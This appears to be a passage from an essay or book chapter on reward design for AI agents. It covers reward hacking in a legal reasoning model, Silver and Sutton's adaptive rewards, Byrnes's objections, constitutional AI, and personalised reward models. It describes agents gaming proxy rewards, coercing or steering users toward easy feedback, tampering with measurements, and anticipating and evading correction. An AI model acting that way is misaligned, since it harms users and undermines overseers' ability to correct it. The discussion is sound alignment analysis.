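*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Out of 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

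Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that this helps less with each round. They can also use several reward models, or score outputs pessimistically when there is little evidence about them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such measures reduced the damage. Both methods restore some of the uncertainty that a value learner has from the start and that RLHF loses by using a single estimate.

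### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid using a learned reward. A proof checker can check whether a proof is valid, and tests can check whether a program gives the right results. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then used a proof checker to generate a hundred million more, without anyone having to judge them.

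An automatic check is free of drift, fatigue and bias toward confident prose, but it is a goal specified in advance, which reinforcement learning had seemed to make unnecessary. Mathematics belongs with chess among Hutter's special cases, in which people can already define success. Someone must still state the theorem in formal language, and that statement determines what counts as a proof. In programming, the tests usually cover only part of what the user wants, so a model can pass them without doing the job.

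A reward that includes a correct check can still train the wrong behavior if it also includes easier checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a reward that gives separate points for a correct answer and for putting the answer in a box. When the problems are too hard for the model, it can earn only the points for the box, so it learns to present its answers perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero.

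Automatic checks offer only limited help in the case of the driving examiner. A program can check whether the car stayed in its lane or stopped at a red light, but designers would have to write a rule for everything else the examiner notices, which would again require them to define good driving.

### A reward function that the user adapts

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a way to combine measured rewards with human guidance. Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. He has since left to found the company Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

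Silver and Sutton argue that human judgments limit what a system can learn. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject one that would have turned out well. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. A report on the taste from someone who ate the cake still counts as grounded, because it is a consequence of the agent's action. Other examples are exam results, heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

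No single measurement covers what people want, so they suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user says "improve my fitness", the reward might be

$$r=w_1\times\text{steps}+w_2\times\text{sleep}+w_3\times\text{heart health}$$

with weights that the network sets. If the user later reports being exhausted, the network might lower $w_1$ and raise $w_2$. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. The lower level trains the agent to do well on the measurements, and the upper level adjusts the reward to improve the user's feedback. They hope that a small amount of human data will then support a large amount of independent learning.

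The proposal has much in common with value learning, since the possible weights resemble a pool of candidate goals and the user's feedback helps to choose between them for as long as the agent runs. It keeps more of the examiner's convenience than a frozen reward model does, because the user can respond to things nobody foresaw.

But the feedback is something to maximize, not evidence about a fact, so the problems of riggable learning return. Suppose the agent counts only steps and foresees that an exhausted user will complain. It has a reason to prevent the complaint if it judges its plans by its present weights, and a reason to steer the user toward weights that are easy to satisfy if it judges them by the weights it expects to have later. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton mention a third possibility, that the user's feedback is itself the agent's overall objective, which would make the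 agent a reward maximizer of the kind Dewey described. An uninfluenceable learning process would avoid steering, but designers would have to specify what the feedback is evidence of, and the chapter's sketch doesn't include this.

These motives matter more for the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind than for today's language models. Those agents would learn throughout their lives, act on their own in the world, and plan with a model that predicts their rewards. Turner's argument does not cover systems that plan this way.

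### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the alignment of this type of agent, replied in the post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that such agents may be the future of AI but denies that the proposal would make them safe. He says researchers have understood the flaws since at least 2011, citing Dewey's *Learning What to Value*.

Byrnes first considers what would maximize the suggested rewards. If the reward is the user's step count, a powerful agent could force the user to exercise without end, or take the step counter and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward is a Spanish exam result, the agent could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to force the user to give positive feedback.

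Silver had addressed such worries on a DeepMind podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress if it began to fill the world with paperclips, and would change course, but that making this safe still needed a great deal of research. Byrnes answers that if signals of distress and happiness are part of the reward, the agent can increase its reward by altering the people who produce those signals.

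Byrnes argues that the two-level design does not help if all the rewards it can choose from are dangerous. Byrnes imagines an upper level that can combine 100 measurements in any proportions, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit" because every combination is bad, however cleverly the system chooses among them.

Engineers now train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. But it would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it. Feedback also comes too late if the agent has already carried out a plan that people cannot undo.

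Byrnes raises the separate difficulty that agents of this kind typically choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the reward itself in unfamiliar situations. Like Turner, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid addictive drugs. An agent might likewise protect the values it has already learned against its own reward function.

Byrnes gives examples of rewards that go wrong, but he does not prove that no combination of measurements is safe, and his examples assume a very powerful agent. An exercise app that can only send messages can't attach anything to a paint shaker. Its users could correct a badly chosen reward, so the two-level design might serve them well. But Silver and Sutton present their proposal as a way to steer agents with superhuman abilities. Byrnes's objection is persuasive for those agents, because adjusting the weights later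 does not stop an agent from influencing the adjustment.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered there. The post also discusses a talk in which Sutton asks why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that the chapter itself predicts what future agents will do by reasoning about their algorithms, and thinks their motives can be predicted the same way. Byrnes has no solution either, but believes a suitable reward function probably exists.

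In the comments, a reader suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes expects that companies can train the flagrant cheating out of current models by ordinary means, but doubts that this would work for agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning.

### Goals stated in ordinary language

Byrnes challenges Silver and Sutton to write out their reward function, and stresses that engineers write such functions in source code, not natural language. But the code can now give a written instruction to a language model and use the model's verdict as the reward, which changes what designers have to write. Byrnes thinks that adding such a learned component changes the form that cheating takes without removing it.

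Anthropic has used this approach since 2022, when it introduced constitutional AI. In this method, a language model compares pairs of answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons used to train a reward model. The company's current constitution for its Claude models explains how they should act and why.

A written goal can draw on concepts that the model has already learned from human writing. The designers of Hibbard's corporate server had to find something in its model of the world that represented friendship, whereas designers who write a constitution can use the word "friendship". They still specify the goal in advance, but leave much of the detail to the model's understanding of the words. That understanding now serves as an evidence rule that the designers did not write and cannot easily inspect.

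A constitution also works only if training makes the model act on it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misbehavior when it faced fictional dilemmas itself fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits.

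These experiments suggest that explaining the reasons for good behavior can work better than drilling the behavior, but it is less clear how far the benefit extends. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account is compatible with the experiments, since Kutasov and colleagues also found a kind of training that helped only on the test it resembled. Designers who state a goal in words may therefore avoid having to write a formula, but they then have to find out whether the model acts on those words in situations they did not test.

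A company's constitution also applies to everyone who uses its models. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried instead to build a separate reward model for each person. The person first comments on a few examples of an agent's behavior. A language model then suggests what the person seems to be paying attention to and other features they might consider, and the person responds. Next, it asks about the example it is least sure how to classify. The resulting reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and judges new behavior in light of it, rather than a formula.

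In the first of two studies, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behavior in a small simulated orchard, where agents gather apples and garbage. The participants used 12 criteria between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. The personal reward models' predictions matched participants' later judgments 68 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. Both figures weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally. A small neural network trained on all the participants' labels together did no better than chance.

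In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car. Reflection raised accuracy from 53 to 65 percent, but an ordinary network trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79 percent without any dialogue. The participants agreed with one another more than in the first study, and the network was given a list of each dilemma's features. Dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and there are few labeled examples.

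Several participants changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, which fits London and Mohseni's argument that people gain by working out what they want. The same suggestions could also lead a person toward a definition that is easy to satisfy, and accuracy in predicting the person's later verdicts would not reveal this. The studies measured how well the reward models predicted those verdicts, not how an agent would behave after being trained with the models. Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments suggest that a reward model's predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how the agent will behave.
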